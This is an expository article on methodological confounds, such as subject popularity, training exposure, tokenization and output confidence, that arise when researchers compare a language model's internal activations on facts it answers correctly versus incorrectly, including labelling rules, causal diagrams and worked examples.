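# Confounds in comparing how language models process known and unknown facts

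## What a known-versus-unknown comparison measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model puts most of its probability on "France". Models also complete such sentences wrongly, often just as fluently. To find the cause, researchers usually collect many facts, sort them by whether the model answers them correctly, run both groups through the model and compare the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A fact is known if the model answers it correctly under some stated rule, and unknown if the model answers it wrongly. These labels describe the model's behaviour and do not establish whether its parameters hold the fact.

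A model's errors are concentrated on subjects that appeared rarely in its training data, and those subjects differ from famous ones in many ways besides whether the model knows the facts about them. If the model processes known and unknown facts differently, any of these other differences may be the cause.

### One famous person and one obscure one

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the names Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston to contrast recall with its absence. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model can produce "Honolulu" from what it has learned about him. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", it may have learned nothing about her and produce "Portland". If an activation in the middle of the network is large on the first prompt and small on the second, the obvious interpretation is that it indicates whether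 the model has the answer.

A difference in how a model processes Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston might just as well reflect how often it has seen each name as whether it knows the fact. Obama has far more training exposure (occurrences in the training text) and far more popularity (attention in the world). Researchers estimate popularity from Wikipedia page views because they can rarely count training text directly. "Barack" almost identifies one man by itself, while thousands of people are named "Brenda" or "Johnston", so the model must combine the first and last names, and even then the prompt may not identify a single person. The tokenizer may split the two full names into different numbers of pieces, which shifts the position of every later word. "Honolulu" often appears near Obama's name in text, and no city is associated with Johnston in that way. The model will probably also be more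 confident about one answer than the other. In Cheang and colleagues' figure, the relation differs too, with "studied in" in the Obama prompt and "was born in" in the Johnston prompt.

Some of these differences alter a model's behaviour on tasks that require no factual knowledge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Niu and colleagues (2025), who found that induction heads, components that copy a pattern from earlier in the prompt, copy rare tokens less well than common ones, although the logic of copying is the same for both. A rare name can therefore weaken an internal signal for reasons unrelated to whether the model knows the fact.

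Models can answer confidently even when they don't know a fact. *DECK* (2026), which classifies model errors by consistency and confidence, covers questions with fixed wording such as "What is X's occupation?". For little-known people, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave the most common answer to that wording, such as "politician", and repeated it confidently across samples.

### How a model recalls a fact

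Most attempts to explain factual errors start from an account of successful recall. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, two kinds of component add to the vector at each token position. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) add the result of transforming that position's vector alone. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the final position after the last layer.

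Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall facts. First, early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes. Information about the relation then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the attribute the prompt asks for. Cheang and colleagues restate this account with the emphasis on the subject. In their version, early layers enrich the last subject token, middle-layer attention carries the subject information to the final position, and upper layers extract the answer. Recall could fail at any of these three steps.

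When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject tokens across a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked at earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject. To test enrichment, they projected the subject vector onto the vocabulary and measured the share of its top 50 tokens that were plausible attributes, meaning tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the later layers. Cancelling the early MLPs cut it by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. For extraction, they found that in 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer wrote the eventual answer to the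 final position as its top token. Just before that, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention was selecting it from among many candidates.

The models answered all of these queries correctly, so the account gives no direct evidence about errors. A wrong answer could come from a failed step, or from the same three steps running normally on a misleading association. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, argue that either enrichment or extraction can fail, and sort errors by which one did.

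Correct answers also come from a mix of processes. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know where she was born, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, the dataset behind Geva and colleagues' sample. They judged that 510 probably rested on such heuristics and that 365 concerned facts too unpopular for the model to have memorised. When they analysed the cases separately, examples of exact recall again pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, while guesses and heuristics depended heavily on late MLPs at the final position. Comparing known with unknown facts may therefore mean comparing two mixtures of processes.

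The architecture also matters. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early MLPs played the expected role in GPT and LLaMA models, but that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They tested only 100 correctly completed facts per model, and one intervention did not confirm the pattern until they replaced it with a stronger one. Still, a weak MLP signal on an unknown fact in Qwen would be poor evidence of failed recall.

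### The measuring tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the usual definition, a mapping from an internal representation to a property of interest. For example, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind could predict an athlete's sport from Pythia 2.8B's activations at the last token of the athlete's name, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. A probe for known versus unknown facts learns whatever predicts that label, so if fame predicts it, the probe can succeed by detecting fame.

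AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen known fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The value does not depend on what causes the separation.

Geva and colleagues counted attributes with the logit lens, which passes a vector from the middle of the network through the model's output layer to show which tokens that vector would favour if processing stopped there. They warn that the method only approximates what the vector encodes, especially in early layers.

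Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. In the version Choe and colleagues describe, a clean run processes the prompt normally, and a corrupted run adds noise to the subject's token vectors until the model loses the answer. They then repeat the corrupted run with one activation restored to its clean value. If the right answer has probability 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.30 after the restoration, the indirect effect of that activation is 0.28. This is stronger evidence than a probe can supply, because patching changes the computation. But it does not remove the imbalance between groups, because an activation copied from the Obama prompt into the Johnston prompt carries everything it encodes about Obama, including his fame.

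A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has its own strength on every token. Researchers like latents because many of them respond to something a person can name. They search through thousands of latents for the ones that best separate known from unknown facts, and a latent that tracks popularity will do well in that search.

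### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to control for a variable depends on its place among the causes. Popularity in the world leads to training exposure, which affects the internal state under study, such as the strength of the subject vector in a middle layer. Exposure also affects correctness by other routes, for instance because the model has learned the answer's name better or has better extraction heads for facts of that kind. The internal state may itself affect correctness, through the output distribution and so through the model's confidence. Factors outside this chain also affect correctness, such as a surname that hints at the answer or wording that favours one answer.

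Some evidence supports the arrows out of exposure. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text of OLMo, a model family with public training data. They then measured how well a single linear map could approximate the model's step from subject to object. The map's quality, judged by whether editing the subject vector changed the answer as intended, correlated with average co-occurrence at r = 0.82 across relations and checkpoints, and it also rose with recall accuracy. These are correlations between averages for whole relations, so they don't rule out that some relations are easier to learn as well as more frequent. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a similar pattern across subjects. In the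 Polish model Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose from 0.06 for the least-viewed tenth of Wikipedia subjects to 0.68 for the most-viewed tenth, and an internal familiarity score rose with it. Brzezinka names popularity as a plausible common cause of both.

Exposure is then a confounder: it influences the internal state and the correctness of the answer, and can link them even if neither affects the other. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, brought the standard remedy to this field. The direct test of a training-data effect would be to retrain the model on altered text, which is seldom affordable. With a causal diagram in hand, one can instead estimate the effect of X on Y by adjusting for the confounders Z:

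P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Adjusting for a confounder means splitting the data by its value, measuring the relation between X and Y within each part, and averaging the results, weighted by each part's share of the data. The causal diagram determines which variables belong in Z, the set to adjust for, so the estimate is reliable only if the diagram is correct. Popularity is also an imperfect proxy for exposure, so adjusting for page views alone leaves some confounding.

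Whether a study should control for exposure depends on its claim. If the claim is that an activation tracks how well the model knows a subject in general, its correlation with exposure is part of the finding, because a model learns what it knows through exposure. Controlling for exposure would then remove what the study is trying to measure. But many studies make a narrower claim, that the activation shows whether the model can answer a particular question about a subject. This claim has to hold among equally familiar subjects, where the model still gets some questions right and others wrong.

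A mediator lies on the path between cause and effect, and the main one here is output confidence. Cheang and colleagues observed that when little subject information reaches the final position, the output distribution spreads over many possible answers and its entropy rises. In that account, confidence is a result of the mechanism, so comparing only known and unknown facts with equal confidence removes part of the mechanism's effect and may hide a real difference. Adjusting for confidence makes sense for the separate, practical question of whether an internal signal predicts errors better than the model's own output probabilities. The order of computation helps distinguish mediators from confounders. Training precedes the prompt, early layers precede late ones, and the output distribution comes last, so confidence in the answer cannot cause the subject vector computed before it.

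Correctness is a collider, a variable with two causes, and selecting on it creates a correlation between them. A model can be right because the subject appeared often in its training data or because the subject's name hints at the answer. Suppose a dataset has 100 famous subjects and 100 obscure ones, and half of each group have names that hint at the answer. The model gets every famous subject right, but gets an obscure one right only when the name hints at the answer. A researcher who keeps only the correct answers is left with 100 famous subjects, half of whom have such names, and 50 obscure subjects, all of whom do. Fame and having such a name were unrelated in the full dataset but are correlated in the selected one, so an activation that responds to the form of a name will look like a sign of obscurity.

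Google DeepMind's athlete study shows how easily a filter on correct answers can let in lucky guesses. The team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than 50% of its probability on the right sport out of three, a threshold meant to limit this problem. They note in a footnote that if the model had guessed at random for a thousand athletes it did not know, a filter on correct answers would have kept about 333 of them.

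### A thousand facts

An invented dataset shows how large a gap popularity alone can produce. It contains 500 facts about popular subjects and 500 about obscure ones. The model answers 400 of the popular facts correctly and 100 of the obscure ones. An internal score is 0.8 for every popular subject and 0.4 for every obscure one, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Known facts | Unknown facts | Internal score |
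|---|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Obscure subjects | 100 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Mean score | 0.72 | 0.48 | |

The known facts have an average score of (400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 500 = 0.72, and the unknown facts average (100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.4) / 500 = 0.48. The AUROC compares each of the 500 known facts with each of the 500 unknown ones, which makes 250,000 pairs. The known fact scores higher in 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs and lower in 100 × 100 = 10,000. The remaining 80,000 are ties and count half. The AUROC is therefore (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80, which many readers would take as evidence of a fairly good detector of what the model knows.

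Within each popularity group, the detector does not separate known facts from unknown ones. All 500 popular subjects score 0.8, including the 100 with wrong answers, and all 500 obscure subjects score 0.4, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups. If known facts scored higher than unknown ones within each group, the within-group AUROC would exceed 0.5, and popularity alone would not explain the overall AUROC of 0.80.

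Given these numbers, the score could be a by-product of exposure, or it could be the step through which exposure produces right answers. The adjustment formula can't distinguish the two here because it requires the rate of correct answers for popular subjects with a score of 0.4, and the dataset has no such subjects. Distinguishing them would require either subjects of equal popularity whose scores differ, or an intervention that changes the score and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.

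Real data can come close to this pattern. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly for 5% of subjects in the lowest of three popularity bins and 52% in the highest. They then used only the subject's monthly page views to distinguish correct answers from unassociated errors, which are wrong answers that depend little on the subject. The AUROC was 0.87 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B. On Mistral, a probe that used the model's subject vectors reached 0.81.

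## Labelling facts as known or unknown

Researchers use several rules to label facts as known or unknown. The choice of rule affects how well page views, or any internal score, separate the two groups, and each rule makes the groups differ in ways that have little to do with knowledge.

### The rules in use

The easiest rule to apply compares the model's greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step, with a reference string. Researchers used a rule of this kind to select the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that they treat as known to GPT-2 XL. String matching can produce both false positives and false negatives. Saynova and colleagues found that eight of the 1,209 prompts contain the word "not", so the "correct" completion makes a false statement. For Haydn Bendall, whose origin the reference gives as Essex, one of GPT-2 XL's top three completions is "England", which a string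 match would count as wrong although Essex is in England.

Because the whole string has to match, longer names give the model more chances to fail, so the unknown group tends to contain longer answers. The rule also relies on a single wording. If the usual completion of that wording happens to be right for a subject, the fact is labelled known even if the model has learned nothing about the subject.

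Sampling several answers gives a graded label instead. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each question at temperature 1, which samples in proportion to the model's own probabilities. A second language model graded each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct (right, but at a different level of detail) or impossible to judge. The researchers divided the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, and counted the question as answered if the result exceeded 0.5.

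This rule makes the label depend on output confidence. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, its greedy answer is right, but five or more of eight samples will be right only about 17% of the time. Facts that the model answers correctly but with low confidence therefore move to the unknown group, and an internal signal that only follows confidence will separate the groups better than it would under the greedy rule. Individual labels are also noisy with only eight samples. At a probability of 0.6, the right answer makes up a majority in only 59% of sets of eight. Calderon and colleagues showed by resampling that eight answers determine the overall share of answered questions to within about half a percentage point, but that share can stay steady while the labels of facts near the threshold change.

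Many researchers drop the borderline facts. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, for example, keep only subjects for which a model gets at least two attributes right or all of them wrong. This makes the labels cleaner but usually widens the popularity gap between the known and unknown groups. Suppose a model is given 500 facts about popular subjects and always gets 300 right, always gets 50 wrong and answers 150 inconsistently. For 500 facts about obscure subjects, it always gets 50 right, always gets 300 wrong and answers 150 inconsistently. If a majority threshold labels half of each set of inconsistent facts as known, popular subjects make up 75% of the known group and 25% of the unknown group. Without the inconsistent facts, they make up 86% and 14%. The discarded facts were split evenly between popular and obscure subjects, so they were the most useful ones for a matched comparison.

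Studies that use causal tracing, the noise-and-restore form of activation patching, often add filters on the form of the answer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of a layer's many parallel sub-networks. They kept a CounterFact fact if it met three conditions:

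- The true object and a false alternative were both single tokens.
- The model's logit (its score for a token before conversion to a probability) was at least 1.0 higher for the true object, which makes that object about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative.
- Noise on the subject cut this margin by at least 0.5.

They had to scan 390 facts to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B.

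The single-token filter selects mostly short, common names, and which names pass depends on the model's tokenizer. The margin filter selects on confidence. The noise filter keeps facts whose answer depends on the subject. This removes some prompts whose wording alone happens to produce the answer, but it also guarantees that tracing has an effect to restore. None of these filters requires a correct answer. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the model has to rank "Virginia" above "Milan", but it can still rank a third word above both.

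Lu and colleagues do not compare known with unknown facts, and they found the same overall pattern with looser filters on a validation set that shared only 15 of its 256 facts with the original set. Applying their filters only to the known facts would confound a comparison with unknown facts, because the filtering itself would make the two groups differ in answer length and confidence.

The remaining rule labels facts without testing the model, counting a famous subject as known and an obscure or invented one as unknown. Saynova and colleagues use it as one filter among several, treating subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views as likely to be memorised. Used alone, the rule makes the label identical to popularity, so no later adjustment can separate the two. It also mislabels many facts. Based on the rates that Calderon and colleagues report, Gemini-3-Pro, answering directly, knew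 about 84% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and about 60% of those from the least-viewed fifth, so the rule would mislabel about 16% of the popular facts and 60% of the obscure ones. In smaller models, more of the errors are popular facts wrongly labelled as known. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, failed on about half of Cheang and colleagues' most popular subjects.

### Why a correct answer need not be recall

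Saynova and colleagues judged that the model likely relied on heuristics for 510 of 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The wording alone favoured the answer in 335 of these, the subject's name alone in 155, and both in 20. For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject's tokens raised the probability of the answer. In one recurring pattern, the prompt asked for the subject's religion and the answer was always "Islam". After also excluding prompts about unpopular subjects, the researchers were left with 478, about 40%, that may reflect exact recall. Some of these may still be guesses, because one prompt is not enough to tell whether a model's answer is stable.

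Saynova and colleagues built new test sets, PrISM, for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, each separating four scenarios. They took facts from LAMA, an earlier collection of triples, for seven relations such as place of birth and capital city, and put each fact into at least five wordings. They labelled an answer confident if it appeared among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings, and a guess if it appeared there for only one. Answers that appeared for two to four wordings were in neither group.

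| Scenario | Subject | Condition on the answer | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real, more than 1,000 page views | Correct, confident, no cue detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented name | Confident, exactly one kind of cue detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan |
| Guesswork | Real, at most 1,000 page views | Of the right type, but not confident | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio (he was from Philadelphia) |
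| Generic language modelling | Opening of a Wikipedia sentence | Next word is not a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the": book |

They looked for three kinds of cue. Lexical overlap means that the answer's text appears in the subject. To test for name bias, they asked the model in which city or country the name is common, and checked whether the top ten predictions included its answer to the full question. To test for prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the top ten predictions still included that answer.

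Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. To keep high-probability answers from dominating the average, they divided each effect by the drop in probability caused by the noise. In GPT-2 XL, exact recall produced a clear peak at the middle-layer MLPs over the last subject token, where earlier work had located stored facts. That position was not critical for generic language modelling, which depended on late layers at the last token. Guesswork also depended most on the late layers. In their earlier preprint, they also noted a smaller rise for guesses at the last subject token, which in the Llama models was slightly larger than the late-layer effect. Heuristics produced several peaks of similar size, with no decisive position.

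The average result for a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts again peaked at the middle-layer MLPs over the last subject token. Someone who saw only that average would have concluded that the model looks facts up there, although the heuristic and guesswork prompts, 67% of the total, do not support that conclusion on their own.

Blocking the final position's attention to the subject also affected the four scenarios differently. The probability of the answer fell by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text, and did not fall for heuristics. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by about 50% for guesses and generic text, and by 15% to 45% for exact recall. A small neural network trained on the causal-tracing effects classified the four scenarios with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

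These comparisons do not isolate the difference between recall and guessing. The exact-recall subjects all have more than 1,000 page views and the guesswork subjects do not, so popularity could account for part of every difference between them. Confidence also affects the results. When Saynova and colleagues traced the prompts with the lowest answer probabilities instead of the highest, the effects at the last token grew, although the scenario labels had not changed. The GPT-2 XL exact-recall set also contains only 191 distinct facts in 1,322 prompts, so its prompts are far from independent.

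The cue tests also miss some heuristics. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where no test detected a cue. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. Together with the 8,352 heuristic prompts in the final dataset, this gives a miss rate of about 17% for invented subjects. More than half the misses concerned capital cities, for which the name test does not apply.

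### Why a wrong answer need not mean missing knowledge

Facts labelled unknown are also of different kinds. Cheang and colleagues sort wrong answers by how strongly they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. Calderon and colleagues ask whether the model has stored the fact at all. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact appeared in training, and it *recalls* an encoded fact if it can also answer ordinary questions about it. Encoding and recall failures can produce the same wrong answer, but Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, suggest larger models or more data for encoding failures and better use of stored facts for recall failures.

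The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test encoding. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears and has it continue, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Four questions test knowledge. Two direct ones ask for the bassist, and two reversed ones ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

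A model encodes a fact if it passes either encoding test, and knows it only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge with and without thinking (text the model generates before it answers), but tested encoding only without it. They graded about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

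| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Known without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Gemma models are the most relevant for comparing activations because researchers can download them and inspect them internally. Of the facts that each model did not know without thinking, about 63% were encoded in the 27B model, 36% in the 4B model and 14% in the 1B model. A signal of absent knowledge that separates known from unknown facts well in a small model may therefore fail in a larger one because most of the facts labelled unknown there are encoded.

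Recall failures are disproportionately common for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% respectively, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smaller Gemma models. Removing facts that the model never stored will therefore leave much of the popularity imbalance.

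Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the source text, and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and in nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models often store the association in a usable form but can't produce the answer when the question is reversed. The pattern persisted when they included facts the model had not encoded and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

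The test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it, which inflates the number of recall failures. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds once in two attempts, with a passage of about 100 words to help it, but it must succeed in four attempts out of four to count as knowing the fact. The passage may also let a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing objects that are hard to guess from the text. Moving the threshold between correct and incorrect changed the percentages but not the main findings.

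### A procedure for labelling

No rule avoids all these problems, but a researcher can keep more information than a single right-or-wrong mark and postpone some of the choices.

1. Fix the wording that the internal measurement will use, and label the fact for that wording. Ask each fact in at least four other wordings to see whether the answer is stable. Treat the reversed question as a separate item, since its subject is a different name.
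2. Record the greedy answer, its probability, and the share of correct answers among about 20 samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6, 20 samples put it in the majority about 76% of the time, against 59% for eight.
3. Accept alternative names and multi-token answers, and give answers at a coarser level of detail a category of their own. Check a sample of the grades by hand, with more checks in the unknown group.
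4. Split at a majority for the main analysis and keep the wavering facts. Repeat the analysis without them, and report the popularity of both groups each time.
5. Apply the name and pronoun tests to every right answer, and flag the answers that a cue could explain. Deleting them would remove facts that the model does know about people with typical names.
6. Test the wrong answers with a source passage cut off before the answer, and divide the unknown facts into encoded and not encoded. Repeat the test with another subject's name in the passage. If the model still gives the answer, the passage is probably supplying it.
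7. Record page views, but never use them to assign a label.

If the model repeats a default answer across samples and wordings, such as "politician" for a person's occupation, the fact will count as known whenever that answer happens to be right. The cue tests will catch some of these cases, but Saynova and colleagues' miss rate of 17% suggests that some obscure subjects whose names hint at the answer will still end up in the known group.

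Faulty reference answers and badly worded questions are concentrated in the unknown group, so that group may include facts the model knows. Calderon and colleagues hand-checked the 237 facts on which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 (18%). In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors. Facts near the threshold will also be labelled known or unknown by chance, which makes a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The encoding test can miss a stored fact if neither the passage nor the question brings it out, and can count a fact as stored when the model only worked it out from the passage.

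## Measuring how the two groups differ before looking inside the model

After labeling each fact as known or unknown, a researcher can measure how much the two groups differ in popularity, token frequency, prompt length and output confidence without recording any activations. These measurements require only the text, some public statistics and the model's output probabilities. Any of these properties alone may separate known from unknown facts.

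### Popularity

In 2023 Mallen, Asai and colleagues used PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that vary widely in popularity, to show that models recall more about subjects with more Wikipedia page views. Page views then became a standard proxy for popularity. The same year, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models learn common facts much more easily than rare ones, and that making a model larger helps mostly with the common ones.

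A single fact has several popularities, and they can point in different directions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, separate four:

- The subject's popularity is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it.
- The true answer's popularity is the same count for the correct object.
- The generated answer's popularity is the same count for whatever the model answered.
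- Co-occurrence is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Ni and colleagues compute it once for the true answer and once for the generated one.

They asked up to six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The table gives the medians for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). It has separate rows for the generated answer only where that answer was wrong, because a correct generated answer is the same as the true answer.

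| Median | Films, right | Films, wrong | Songs, right | Songs, wrong | Birthplaces, right | Birthplaces, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's language editions | 22 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| True answer's language editions | 28 | 21 | 64 | 31.5 | 132 | 75 |
| Articles naming subject and true answer | 9 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Generated answer's language editions | – | 5 | – | 39 | – | 186 |
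| Articles naming subject and generated answer | – | 2 | – | 4.5 | – | 1 |

The subjects of right and wrong answers differ only modestly here, but the answers themselves differ far more. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it typically named a big city, with pages in 186 languages against 75 for the true birthplace. It also gave the same few cities repeatedly. Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the truth, or more closely associated with the subject. These birthplace data fit that conclusion well, but the typical wrong film director was much less popular than the right one. Models can also differ on the same questions. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were more popular than its right ones, while Llama-3-8B's were less popular (a median of 149 language editions against 191). Researchers therefore need to measure the imbalance for each model separately.

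Popularity tracks correctness largely because facts about popular subjects recur in the training text, and the co-occurrence of subject and answer measures that recurrence more closely than popularity does. Ni and colleagues computed partial rank correlations, which relate one factor to accuracy after removing the linear effect of the others. For Llama-3-8B on songs, the correlation with accuracy was 0.39 for co-occurrence, 0.10 for the subject's popularity and about zero for the true answer's popularity. On films, the correlations for co-occurrence (0.22) and the subject's popularity (0.20) were similar. On birthplaces, the true answer's popularity had the highest correlation, at 0.26, probably because players and their home towns rarely appear in the same article. They also found that at equal co-occurrence, accuracy was higher when the fact made up a larger share of what people write about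 the subject.

Popular wrong answers can also beat facts that the model has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat the choice between a right answer and a frequent rival as a competition between two paths from prompt to answer. Under their assumptions,

P(wrong | prompt) / P(right | prompt) ≳ [π(wrong path) / π(right path)] × [P(wrong | wrong path) / P(right | right path)],

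where π is the relative frequency of a path in training and ≳ means "at least about". In one of their examples, a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Fermi and Einstein as candidates. The model may still choose Einstein, because the theory and his name so often occur together. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. The experiment is better evidence. Across eight model configurations and 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors remained when the model answered separate questions about the deciding facts correctly.

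All these counts are proxies for training exposure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well page views measure it in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted how often the names and aliases of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. The rank correlation between these counts and Wikipedia page views was 0.755 overall, 0.101 among the 1,000 rarest entities and 0.408 among the 1,000 most frequent. For people, it was 0.820 overall, 0.003 among the rarest and 0.557 among the most frequent.

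The overall correlation of 0.755 is inflated. Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 entities of each type and kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent, so much of the correlation comes from the gap between these extremes. The narrow range within each extreme lowers the correlation there. Even so, page views appear to distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones but to be a poor guide to which of two obscure people appeared more often in the model's training data. That is a problem for studies of errors, because the unknown group contains so many obscure subjects.

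Mozafari and colleagues did not test language-edition counts. These are coarser than page views, since a basketball player with pages in seven languages ties with many others, but they are more stable. A death or a film release can multiply a page's views in a month and barely change the number of editions. Direct counts can be inflated by shared names, since a search for "Brenda Johnston" finds everyone with that name. Ni and colleagues dropped film and song questions that involved very frequent, ambiguous names for this reason.

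Another proxy for familiarity is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a name with no context around it. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that this measure correlated with page views at 0.70 on average across 22 models, from 0.51 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.85 for the 32-billion version. Page views are thus a poorer guide to which names are familiar to small models, which researchers most often inspect internally.

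The effect of popularity also varies between larger models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity and compared the lists with facts from Wikipedia and the web. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support, and recall is the share of reference facts that the model's statements cover. The paper measured popularity by the number of statements in an entity's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested 200 entities in each popularity tier.

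| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose. GPT-5.4 covered more facts about popular entities but made more unsupported statements about them. Llama 4 Scout hardly changed, and its differences are within the sampling error of about two points per figure, with 500 sampled statements in each cell. The prompt may explain part of GPT-5.4's pattern, because it calls for 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and only 5 or 10 about less popular ones. Every entity needed at least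 ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of some length, so the lowest tier contains no truly obscure subjects. The figures come from open-ended listing and cannot be applied directly to accuracy on single questions.

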